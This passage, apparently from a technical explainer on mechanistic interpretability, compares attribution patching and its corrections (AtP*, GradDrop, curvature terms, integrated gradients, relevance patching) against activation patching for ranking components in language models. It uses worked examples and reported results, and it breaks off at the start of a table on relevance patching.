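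Suppose the estimates take four passes, as in plain attribution patching, and a researcher wants the top three components:

| Estimated order | Cost of top 1 | Cost of top 2 | Cost of top 3 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order, no estimation cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All three in the right places | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3.8 |
| An unimportant component comes first | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4.5 |
| The third component is in place 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 5,004 | 12.5 |

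The false positive in the third row adds one pass, because patching that component shows that its effect is small. The false negative in the last row adds almost 5,000 passes. It also increases the number of passes needed to find the top 4 and every longer list, since each includes the missed component.

The last column is a summary that Kramár and colleagues use to compare methods at a glance. They divide each cost by *K*, which is the cost with a perfect order, and take a weighted geometric mean:

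> relative cost = exp( Σ (1/*K*) × log(cost of top *K* / *K*) / Σ (1/*K*) )

The weights of 1/*K* give short and long lists similar influence, so the values of *K* from 10 to 99 together count for about as much as those from 100 to 999. The logarithm keeps one very large cost from outweighing the others, so the false negative in the table raises the relative cost from 3.8 to only 12.5.

These figures measure how well a method ranks components, but in a real search a researcher would not know when to stop checking. Kramár and colleagues could tell when a method had found the top *K* components because they had already measured every effect. A researcher who has verified the first 1,000 components in a ranking can't tell from the results whether another important one is in place 5,000.

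### Models, components and prompts

Kramár and colleagues ran the test on four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They ranked attention components (queries, keys, values and head outputs) separately from neurons because they expected the two groups to have effects of different sizes. They used noising patches and measured the effect on the negative log probability of the correct token.

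| Prompts | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and country | Barcelona, then "Country:" | Beijing, then "Country:" | Neurons |
| One IOI pair | Michael and Jessica go to the bar, and Michael gives a drink | The same, but Ashley gives the drink | Attention |
| Random text | A sentence about a festival | An unrelated sentence about rules | Both |
| 120 IOI pairs | Two of six names | The same two names and a third | Attention |
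| 100 "a"/"an" pairs | An object that takes "a", such as a drum | An object that takes "an", such as an onion | Neurons |

Kramár and colleagues tested so few prompts because calculating the costs required measuring the true effect of every component, which attribution patching is meant to avoid. Even the shortest prompt, the city prompt, has seven tokens, counting the marker at the start, so there are about 5.2 million neurons to patch in Pythia-12B. The single IOI pair has 15 tokens and about 86,000 attention components.

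The city pair and the random text were chosen so that even the smallest model predicted the next token well on both prompts. The results may therefore be less informative about prompts where a model is unsure or wrong.

### The competing methods

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with four ways of using activation patching alone:

- Iterative search patches components individually in random order, although with many prompt pairs it can first try each component on a few pairs and then concentrate on the most promising ones.
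- Subsampling patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of the sets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't.
- The blocks method patches fixed groups of components, then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- The hierarchical method puts small groups inside larger ones and keeps splitting the groups with the largest effects.

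On the city prompt, a random search through the neurons of Pythia-12B would take about 2.6 million passes on average to reach the most important one. The blocks method is much faster, but just patching each block once takes more than 20,000 passes, even with 250 neurons per block, the largest size tested.

The hierarchical method can do far better if only one neuron has any effect. Splitting each group into three would then locate that neuron in about 42 passes. In a real model many neurons have some effect, so the search has to follow many groups.

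All the methods except iterative search assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' individual effects. This assumption fails when components interact, as the *a* × *b* example showed. Attribution patching can rank individual components without this assumption, because it never patches them together.

The comparison was fair to subsampling and the blocks and hierarchical methods because Kramár and colleagues tried several settings for them, such as different block sizes, and kept the ones with the lowest relative cost. They used five random seeds for each setting. Attribution patching and its corrected versions have no such settings to tune.

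### Results on single prompt pairs

Attribution patching clearly outperformed all four alternatives. The three alternatives that patch groups of components outperformed the fourth, iterative search, which on a single prompt pair is plain activation patching in random order. Kramár and colleagues plot the compute each method needed as curves on logarithmic axes rather than listing it in a table, so it is easier to see which method needed the least than how much less it needed.

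The two fixes further reduced the compute needed to find the most important components by ranking false negatives higher, such as the queries, keys and neurons that plain attribution patching had placed far too low on the city prompt.

Some important components still ranked far down the order after both corrections. To see how many, Kramár and colleagues calculated how many passes it takes to find 90% of the top *K* rather than all of them. Suppose a method ranks 99 of the top 100 components in the first 150 places and the last one in place 50,000. Finding all 100 takes more than 50,000 passes, but finding 90 takes at most about 150. On the city and IOI pairs, the 90% curves showed that the remaining false negatives of AtP* were a small minority of the important components.

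How much that minority matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a general picture of which layers and positions are involved can probably do without it. But someone trying to reconstruct a mechanism step by step could be missing the component that connects the others, and the 90% measure doesn't account for this.

### When GradDrop costs more than it saves

GradDrop's extra backward passes add to the compute needed for estimation. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so even when the program reuses intermediate results, GradDrop needs 18.5 more backward passes, which take about as much compute as 37 forward passes. If plain attribution patching already ranks the components correctly, those extra passes don't improve the ranking.

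The summary measure makes this look worse than it usually is. Suppose both methods put the top 1,000 components in perfect order, one with an estimation cost of 4 passes and the other with 41:

| | Without GradDrop | With GradDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of top 1 | 5 | 42 |
| Cost of top 10 | 14 | 51 |
| Cost of top 1,000 | 1,004 | 1,041 |
| Relative cost | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The average relative compute more than doubles, although finding the top 1,000 components takes less than 4% more compute. This is because short lists strongly affect the average, and 37 passes are a lot for finding one component.

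In the experiments, AtP* had a higher relative cost across the models on the city and IOI pairs than the version without GradDrop, even though the full curves showed that it avoided false negatives. Kramár and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the full curves as well as this summary measure.

For a list of a given length, GradDrop saves compute if it moves the last missing component up by more than 37 places. When a false negative is thousands of places too low, correcting it saves far more compute than GradDrop uses. A researcher can't know beforehand whether there is such a component, so GradDrop is a worthwhile precaution when verification will run to hundreds of components and a missed one would matter. It is less worthwhile for a quick look at the top ten.

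### Random text and averages over many prompts

The city and IOI pairs may be unusually easy. Each corrupted prompt changes one word, so most of the model computes the same thing on both prompts and the patches are small. In the random pair, the festival sentence and the sentence about rules differ at every token after the starting marker, and patches between them change information about grammar, topic and position in the sentence at once.

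Attribution patching and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on this pair. Kramár and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the method doesn't depend on a clearly defined circuit or a carefully matched corrupted prompt. The result comes from a single pair, but it is informative because larger and less specific changes should make the linear approximation worse.

Subsampling becomes much more competitive when effects are averaged over many pairs, because it can draw a new pair for each run, while the blocks and hierarchical methods have to patch every group on every pair. Attribution patching takes four passes per pair to estimate the effects, and verifying a component then means patching it on every pair. On the 120 IOI pairs, the estimates take 480 passes, about as many as verifying four components.

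Attribution patching still performed well on both sets of pairs, especially with the QK fix for attention components. GradDrop adds the same share of the total compute as on a single pair but corrects fewer false negatives. For effects averaged over a set of pairs, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the QK fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Averaging also affects which components count as important. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to one particular name. If such a component has an effect of 6 on 20 of the 120 pairs and none on the others, its mean effect is 1, and it could rank below a component with an effect of 1.5 on every pair. The low rank is correct by the test's definition, but a researcher studying how the model handles that name would want to find the component.

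### Why a good order can come from poor estimates

Kramár and colleagues compared only ranks, and they didn't assess how common false positives were because verification removes them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared the sizes of the estimated and actual effects, and its result looks much worse, with a weak fit (*R*² = 0.27, slope = 0.531). It scored edges in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions.

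A few unusual edges may cause much of the problem. The edge with the largest estimate is the one whose effect grew quickly at first and then more slowly. It worked slightly against the right answer, so corrupting it raised the logit difference a little, and the estimate greatly exaggerated that rise. Syed and colleagues checked two more outliers and found the same kind of curve. Both started at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens and their positions before the first layer.

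Their explanation is that a blend of two embeddings is an input the model never normally receives. Nanda had suggested a similar explanation for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Kramár and colleagues ranked only attention components and neurons, so their test would not have directly shown this source of error.

A few such outliers can ruin a correlation while barely affecting a search. Suppose six components have these effects:

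| Component | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

Five of the estimates are exact, but the overestimate for F makes the correlation negative, with an *R*² of 0.24. Verifying components in order of estimated effect would still identify the top five after patching six components, one more than with a perfect order.

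An error that scales every estimate by the same factor, such as one half, doesn't change the ranking. Uneven errors often leave the top of the list intact too, because true effects in the Pythia models range over several orders of magnitude. If the estimate for a component with an effect of 1 is three times too small, that component will still rank above one with an effect of 0.01. The same error could easily change the order of two components with effects of 0.02 and 0.01, but neither is likely to matter much.

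Syed and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On IOI, only six edges with absolute estimates above 0.25 were outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. On two of three tasks, the estimates also recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC, an earlier algorithm that tests edges with activation patching. This evidence about false positives is indirect, since an edge can have a real effect and still be missing from a hand-found circuit.

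Zhang and Wang give a clearer example of the same contrast. They compared the rankings of attention heads by estimated and true effect using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The highest value was 0.72, for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, so about 86% of pairs were in the right order. But the average error for the five most important heads in that setting was about half the range of true effects.

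The lowest value, 0.35 in Pythia-410M, means that about 68% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Kramár and colleagues also tested this model, and their results might suggest closer agreement. But Kendall's tau counts every pair equally, including pairs of heads that hardly affect the output, while the compute needed to find the top *K* depends only on where the most important components rank.

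A poor estimate sometimes hides an important component. On IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching put 19 of the 20 most important heads in its own top 20. Zhang and Wang traced the shortfall to errors like the one for head 11 in layer 4. Its estimate was 4.4 times too small, which moved it from 7th by true effect to 27th by estimate. Verifying heads in order of their estimates would reach it 20 passes late, a short delay in a model with 144 heads. A researcher who kept the top 20 without verification would leave it out.

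Short lists can be less reliable. When GPT-2 had to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year, attribution patching found on average only 70% of the top five heads. We can't compare this directly with the 19 out of 20 on IOI, because the tasks and list lengths differ, but it is a reason to verify more components than one intends to keep.

### Evidence from other models

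Kramár and colleagues expected their results to hold for other language models but could not rule out different behaviour, especially in the largest models or those with unusual architectures. They released the study as a preprint in March 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on another model family since. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their comparison because it scores different components.

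The closest thing to a replication is a small comparison by Zhang and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B. They scored all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers, on 30 prompts for each of three tasks. They then replaced the estimates of the top-ranked neurons with true effects, choosing them by either plain attribution patching or AtP*. The error is the sum of the remaining errors as a percentage of the sum of the true effects:

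| Task | Error, plain order | Error, AtP* order | Seconds per layer, plain | Seconds per layer, AtP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 | 3.46 |
| Factual completion | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 | 2.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 | 2.62 |

AtP* reduced the error by at most about 1% of its value and took between 33% and 109% longer. The two methods may not have verified exactly the same number of neurons, but such a small reduction in error has no clear practical benefit.

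This doesn't contradict the results from Pythia. The QK fix doesn't apply to neurons, so the comparison tested only GradDrop. GradDrop also had little to correct, since plain attribution patching already had a total error below 2% before any verification, and in the larger experiment on the same model, its ranking led to nearly perfect recall of the ten most important neurons. Total error is also a poor measure of GradDrop's usefulness. If GradDrop identified one important neuron among 14,336 that plain attribution patching had missed, the total error might hardly change, but finding that neuron could take thousands fewer passes. The comparison does suggest that GradDrop is often unnecessary, even on single prompts, where Kramár and colleagues recommend it.

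The evidence for plain attribution patching covers a wider range of models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects for the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly six times the size of the largest Pythia model. The correlation was 0.983, and 19 of the top 20 heads by estimated effect were also in the top 20 by true effect. The two rankings shared 90% of their top 50 heads and 91% of their top 150.

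The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60, probably because most of the model's 5,120 heads have effects close to zero, so small errors are enough to change their order. The estimates were good for measuring the large effects and choosing the top heads, but not for ranking the rest. The paper used them to select heads, the purpose they suited best, and its comparison covers one task in one model.

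Results from robotics are less reassuring. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the true effects and a rank correlation of 0.972. In the other, π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for instructions with a changed direction, compared with other types of change, but the true effect was negative.

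A large estimate with the wrong sign can give a false positive to someone looking for components that raise the metric, though verification would expose it. For the other types of change in π0.5, the estimates followed the true effects fairly well in early layers but were increasingly too small in later ones. Nanda expected the opposite in language models, where fewer nonlinear steps separate the later layers from the output. These tests patched at the level of layers, and Kramár and colleagues were already unsure that attribution patching would work at that level. But the same method worked well in GR00T N1.7, so the size of the patches alone doesn't explain the failure.

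## Can second-order terms or gradients at several points correct the estimate?

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient at the clean activation stays constant across the whole patch. Researchers can improve the estimate by adding a second-order term, which measures how the gradient is changing at the clean activation, or by measuring the gradient at several points on the way to the corrupted activation. Either correction can remove most of the error for a component. But correcting a single component usually takes more compute than patching it, and patching gives the exact effect.

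### The curvature correction

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding back the curvature term of the Taylor expansion. Suppose a patch moves an activation from *a* to *a* + *δ* in a straight line, and *t* runs from 0 to 1 along it. The metric on this line is *f*(*t*) = *M*(*a* + *tδ*), a function of one number. By the chain rule, each derivative brings in another factor of *δ*:

> *f*′(0) = ∇*M* · *δ*
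>
> *f*″(0) = *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, also called the Hessian. The patching effect is *f*(1) − *f*(0), which equals *f*′(0) + ½ *f*″(0) plus a remainder. Attribution patching keeps only *f*′(0), so its error is ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* plus the remainder. The corrected estimate is

> corrected estimate = ∇*M* · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

For an activation of 768 numbers, *H* has 589,824 entries. A program can avoid building it by computing only the Hessian-vector product (HVP), *Hδ*:

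1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep a record of that computation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with *δ*, which is a single number, and run a second backward pass from it. The result is *Hδ*.
3. Take the dot product of *Hδ* with *δ* and halve it.

For example, let an activation have two numbers, *x* and *y*, and let the metric be *x*²*y*. A patch moves the activation from (1, 2) to (2, 3), so *δ* is (1, 1) and the metric rises by 10, from 2 to 12. The gradient is (2*xy*, *x*²), or (4, 1) at the starting point, so attribution patching estimates a rise of 5. The dot product of the gradient with *δ* is 2*xy* + *x*², and the gradient of that is *Hδ* = (2*y* + 2*x*, 2*x*), or (6, 2). Then *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* is 8, and adding half of it gives a corrected estimate of 9, which falls short of 10 by the third-order term, 1.

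Zhang and Wang prove that the error left after the correction is at most

> *L*₃‖*δ*‖³ / 6

where ‖*δ*‖ is the length of the change and *L*₃ limits how quickly the curvature can vary along the path. For small patches, halving the patch divides the error of attribution patching by about four and the error of the corrected estimate by about eight.

*L*₃ is not known in advance, so Zhang and Wang estimated it for attention heads by measuring the curvature at three points on each path. With these estimates, the bound held for 82% of head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss the sharpest change in curvature, so some exceptions were likely even if the theory is right. In GPT-2 small, the exceptions were concentrated in the first layer, where the typical *L*₃ was 0.065, compared with 0.0001 in the last layer. This agrees with Nanda's expectation that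 components near the output are easier to approximate.

### Taking several steps

The bound allows large errors when a patch is large. In the earlier example of a saturated attention weight, a patch lowers a key's score by 10, which reduces its weight from 0.999 to 0.043. Adding the curvature term changes the estimate from −0.01 to −0.06, but the true change is −0.96.

The correction can also overshoot. If the attention weight starts at 0.9 and the score falls by 10, the plain estimate of −0.90 happens to be right. The curvature term adds another −3.6, for a total of −4.5, although the weight can't fall by more than 0.9.

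Zhang and Wang's solution is to split the patch into *K* equal steps. At each step, the procedure sets the component to the point it has reached, runs the later layers again, and computes a new gradient and a new HVP:

> estimate = Σ [ ∇*M*(*aₖ*) · *δ*/*K* + ½ (*δ*/*K*)ᵀ *H*(*aₖ*) (*δ*/*K*) ], where *aₖ* = *a* + *kδ*/*K* and *k* runs from 0 to *K* − 1

Each step is 1/*K* as long as the full patch, so its error bound is 1/*K*³ as large. The errors of *K* steps can add up, which gives a bound for the whole estimate of

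> *L*₃‖*δ*‖³ / (6*K*²)

Doubling the number of steps therefore divides the bound by four. With five steps, the score in the saturated example falls by 2 at a time:

| Weight at start of step | First-order part | Curvature part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| 0.993 | −0.015 | −0.014 | −0.029 |
| 0.948 | −0.098 | −0.088 | −0.186 |
| 0.712 | −0.410 | −0.174 | −0.584 |
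| 0.251 | −0.376 | +0.187 | −0.189 |

The total is −0.99. Most of it comes from the last two steps, where the curve is steep. The slope and curvature at 0.999 barely reflect that steepness. Ten steps give −0.963 and reduce the error from 0.036 to 0.008, slightly more than the factor of four in the bound. Five steps also correct the overshoot from 0.9, giving −0.94 instead of −4.5.

### Integrated gradients

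Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to explain a network's predictions, follows the same path but uses only first-order gradients. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the slopes along the path gives the total change in the metric:

> *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*) = ∫₀¹ ∇*M*(*a* + *tδ*) · *δ* d*t*

A program can't evaluate the gradient at every point, so it averages the gradients at *S* points and multiplies the average by *δ*. As *S* grows, the estimate approaches the true effect if the metric is smooth along the path.

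A single gradient can account for curvature if it is taken halfway between the original and patched activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this midpoint gradient in its first-order analysis of patching. The slope at the midpoint is approximately *f*′(0) + ½ *f*″(0), the sum that the curvature correction computes with an HVP. For example, if the metric is *b*² and a patch lowers *b* from 2 to 1, the slope at *b* = 1.5 is 3. Multiplying it by the change in *b*, −1, gives an estimate of −3, which is exact.

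For the saturated attention weight, the two approaches compare as follows, with the integrated gradients points placed in the middle of equal intervals:

| Method | Backward passes | Estimated change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | −0.010 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 2 | −0.060 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | 10 | −0.992 |
| Integrated gradients, one point | 1 | −1.126 |
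| Integrated gradients, five points | 5 | −0.964 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 10 | −0.957 |
| True change | | −0.956 |

Integrated gradients is more accurate here with half as many backward passes. The standard bound for the midpoint rule suggests that this advantage extends beyond the example. With *S* points, the error is at most *L*₃‖*δ*‖³ / (24*S*²), which is a quarter of the bound for *S* curvature steps. Each point takes one backward pass, while each curvature step takes two.

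### Results on fourteen model and task pairs

Zhang and Wang's main comparison covers attention heads in models from five families, ranging in size from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were IOI, completing facts, and Greater-Than, which involves completing a range of years. The corrupted prompts swapped the names in IOI and replaced one early token with a random one in the other two tasks. The metric was the log probability of the correct token.

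They measured the top-five error, which is the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. If the true effects run from −1 to 3 and the average error for those heads is 0.4, the top-five error is 10%.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
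| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
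| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 settings, and five steps reduced it in all 13 settings where Zhang and Wang tested them. In the remaining setting for one step, Pythia-410M on IOI, the error more than doubled. They attribute this to patches too large for a single quadratic approximation, as in the overshoot from 0.9. The problem seems to have affected relatively few heads. In separate tests on the same model and task, with other kinds of corruption, one step reduced the typical head's error by 36% to 50%.

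The size of the improvement depended heavily on the task. Five steps removed 60% to 84% of the error on IOI in every model except Pythia-410M, but only 6% to 23% on factual prompts. The lowest errors in the table, for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, are hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang left the other methods out of that row because Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers that the task patches, but this should have affected the results they did report just as much.

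Five curvature steps and ten-point integrated gradients should both be close to exact on a reasonably smooth path, but in the factual results both left an error of about 41% for Gemma-2-2B and 64% for Pythia-410M. A path with very sharp bends could need more points, but on IOI in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Since more points didn't help there and both methods left nearly the same error in the factual results, some of the factual error probably has another source, such as a mismatch between the patch that gave the true effect and the path along which the program computed gradients.

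This also complicates the comparison at equal compute. With ten backward passes per head, the curvature correction was significantly better on two of nine tasks, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, with no significant difference on the other seven. Zhang and Wang emphasise that on IOI in Pythia-410M, five curvature steps beat integrated gradients with 35 points, using less than a third of the compute. However, ten-point integrated gradients had a lower error than either, with the same compute as the five steps. If both methods had reached an error floor, the experiment can't show which follows the path more accurately.

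Zhang and Wang also tested integrated Hessians, a related method for measuring interactions between features. It gives the curvature term a weight of a quarter instead of a half. On all nine tasks, its error was 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points higher than that of five curvature steps.

For a typical head, plain attribution patching was much more accurate than the table suggests. Across all heads in four models, the median error was between 4% and 7% of the estimated component's effect, and one step reduced it by 72% to 90%. The correction hardly changed the overall ranking of heads, but it helped with some important heads near a cut-off. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it moved head 11 in layer 4 from 27th to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th. On Greater-Than in the same model, five steps raised the ranking's recall of the true top five heads from 70% to 83%.

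### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. This must be true for head outputs, because they enter the residual stream linearly.

In their results for neurons, however, most of the error in estimating the effect of patching a neuron's input comes from the neuron's own activation function. Patching the input has the same true effect as patching the output, so any difference between the two estimates must come from that function. The median error was 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs in Pythia-2.8B, and 35.2% and 4.3% in Pythia-410M.

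Zhang and Wang base their conclusion partly on the failure of their local correction, which gave errors above 750%. They describe the correction as ½ *f*″(*z*)*δ*², where *z* is the neuron's input and *f* is the activation function. This estimates an error in the neuron's output. To estimate the resulting error in the metric, they would also have to multiply by the metric's slope with respect to that output.

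Leaving out this slope can produce a large error even when all the curvature is local. Suppose a neuron computes *h* = *z*² and the metric is 0.01*h*. A patch that raises *z* from 1 to 2 raises the metric by 0.03, and attribution patching estimates 0.02. The local curvature is 2, so the correction without the slope adds 1 and gives 1.02. Multiplying the correction by the metric's slope with respect to *h*, which is 0.01, reduces it to 0.01 and brings the estimate to exactly 0.03. The large gap that Zhang and Wang found between local and network curvature has the same problem, because the two are in different units.

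When researchers score neurons by their outputs instead, the curvature correction reduces the error only slightly, by 7% in Pythia-410M and 2% in Pythia-2.8B. Zhang and Wang recommend plain attribution patching for neuron outputs.

The evidence that the curvature correction outperforms AtP* is also weak. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of the main comparison but included it in a smaller one on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts. For attention heads, the error was 4.4% with plain attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP*, 2.6% with GIM (a method that changes the backward pass through the softmax) and 1.0% with the curvature correction. They had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe its attention correction as a linearised softmax, whereas the QK fix that Kramár and colleagues proposed recomputes the softmax exactly. That fix also corrects queries and keys, so it does nothing for the head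 outputs that the test scored.

No one appears to have tested the curvature correction on queries and keys, where saturation causes the largest errors. The QK fix already accounts for the softmax for all queries and keys together. Taking several curvature steps could also correct errors from later layers, but would require treating each query or key separately.

### Flagging unreliable estimates

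Since the curvature term is an estimate of the error, Zhang and Wang use it to decide which results to trust. Their reliability score divides the size of the term by the size of the original estimate:

> reliability score = |*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / (2 |∇*M* · *δ*|)

A score near zero suggests the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. Head 11 in layer 4 had a score of 1.32, and the correction raised its estimate from 0.17 to 0.40, compared with a true effect of 0.77.

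The reliability score depends on the curvature at the starting point, so it can miss a curve that bends later. For the weight of 0.999, it is about 5, which correctly signals a problem. But if the weight starts at 0.5 and the sigmoid's input rises by 10, attribution patching estimates an increase of 2.5, five times the true value. The reliability score is zero in this case because the sigmoid has no curvature at 0.5.

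Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identified estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 1,440 components (40%). These included about 520 of the components with large errors (89%) and missed about 60, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

The score was higher for a component with a bad estimate than for one with a good estimate 70% of the time. Zhang and Wang report that this figure exceeded 97% when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes in activation or the smallest effects. If so, most of the score's ranking mistakes involve components that matter little.

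Zhang and Wang propose computing attribution patching for every component, then correcting only the estimates with high scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation. The benefit was smaller on other models with a threshold of 0.3. Correcting 7% of the components in Pythia-410M lowered the median error by 10%, and correcting 19% in Gemma-2-2B lowered it by 30%. Correcting every attention head in those models lowered it by 72% and 90%, respectively.

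The saving is doubtful even in the best case, because computing the score already requires the HVP. Once *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* is known for a component, adding half of it to the estimate takes almost no extra compute. The 28% therefore can't include the compute used to score every head. The score could save compute if the correction takes several steps. Scoring takes two backward passes per head, and running five steps on 28% of the heads adds an average of 2.8 per head. The total is 4.8, compared with ten for running five steps on every head.

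### The cost of correcting many components

One backward pass gives the slopes for all the components, but a single HVP doesn't give all their curvature terms. If the program applies every component's change at once, the result for component *i* is

> *δᵢ*ᵀ*Hᵢᵢδᵢ* + Σ *δᵢ*ᵀ*Hᵢⱼδⱼ*, summed over every other component *j*

Only the first part belongs in the correction, because the sum contains the interactions between components, which activation patching doesn't include when it patches component *i* alone.

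The interactions can make a correct estimate wrong. In the earlier example where the metric is *a* × *b* and both values fall from 1 to 0, attribution patching gives the exact effect of −1 for noising *a* alone. An HVP for both changes together adds 0.5 because of the interaction, which changes the estimate to −0.5.

The version of integrated gradients that moves all components along their paths at once also gives each a score of −0.5. These scores add up to −1, the effect of patching both components, so each score is a share of the joint effect rather than the component's own effect. Circuit researchers often use this version because it takes only *S* forward and backward passes, however many components there are.

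Interactions are large in real models. Zhang and colleagues compared the combined size of each attention head's interactions with the head's own curvature in Qwen3-8B on IOI. The interactions were typically 5.8 times as large among 32 heads and 77 times as large among all 1,152, so a single HVP for all heads would mostly measure interactions.

Zhang and Wang give formulas that use a separate HVP for each component, but they also describe computing a single HVP for all components and reading off each one's share. Their running times for the larger models suggest that they used separate HVPs there. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, or at least 43 seconds per prompt, far longer than two batched backward passes should take.

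If the correction uses a separate HVP for each component, it loses its main advantage over activation patching. An HVP takes one forward pass and two backward passes to approximate an effect that a patch measures exactly with one forward pass.

Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients with ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task, and they rule the method out for models of this size. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, or about as much compute as three forward passes. Ten points therefore take about thirty forward passes' worth of compute per head, while activation patching takes one. Patching every head would take around 20 GPU-hours, which is within the range they report for their own one-step correction.

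Zhang and colleagues, who include both authors of the earlier study, later timed these methods in the Gemma-2-9B comparison that also tested AtP*. They corrected the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in each layer and left the rest unchanged. For activation patching, they checked as many of the top neurons as they could in about the time their own new method took. The table measures error in the same way as before:

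| Method | IOI error | IOI seconds per layer | Facts error | Facts seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching only | 1.474% | 0.29 | 1.828% | 0.28 |
| Activation patching of the top neurons | 1.292% | 2.61 | 1.725% | 1.29 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 1.321% | 18.69 | 1.758% | 18.70 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | 1.313% | 169.23 | 1.757% | 169.15 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.313% | 73.76 | 1.757% | 73.31 |
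| Activation patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 | 0% | 53.43 |

The partial corrections had similar errors because most of the error was in neurons that none of them corrected, so the running times are more informative. Activation patching of the top neurons was more accurate than the one-step correction and 7 to 14 times faster. Patching all 14,336 neurons took less time than correcting 256 of them with five steps.

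Batching accounts for part of this difference. In a related test on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues ran patches 16 at a time and HVPs one by one, and found that one HVP took about as long as 15 patches. Running HVPs in batches would narrow the gap, but each HVP would still need two backward passes that a patch doesn't. So a correction is worth computing only if it improves the estimates for many components in the same few passes.

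## Do different rules for the backward pass give better estimates?

A correction can improve the estimates for every component in the same few passes if it changes the backward pass itself. Two such methods keep the formula and the forward passes of attribution patching, but replace the slopes at some nonlinear steps with other numbers:

> estimate(*n*) = (*n* on the corrupted prompt − *n* on the clean prompt) · modified backward signal at *n*

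The replacement can estimate the effect of a large change more accurately than the slope does. If a GELU neuron's input falls from 2 to 0, its output falls by 1.95. The slope at 2 is 1.09, which gives an estimated fall of 2.17. Dividing the neuron's clean output by its clean input gives 0.977, and multiplying that by 2 gives the exact fall. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

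### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced in *RelP* (2025), takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of explaining a network's predictions. That method starts with the output and divides it among the activations of the layer below, then the layer below that. Each activation *a* receives a share, called its relevance:

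> relevance = *a* × *ρ*

The propagation coefficient *ρ* takes the place of the gradient. The rules for computing it are designed to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer, so that the shares still add up to the output. RelP multiplies *ρ* by the change in activation instead of the activation itself.

| Step | Ordinary backward pass | RelP rule |
|---|---|---|
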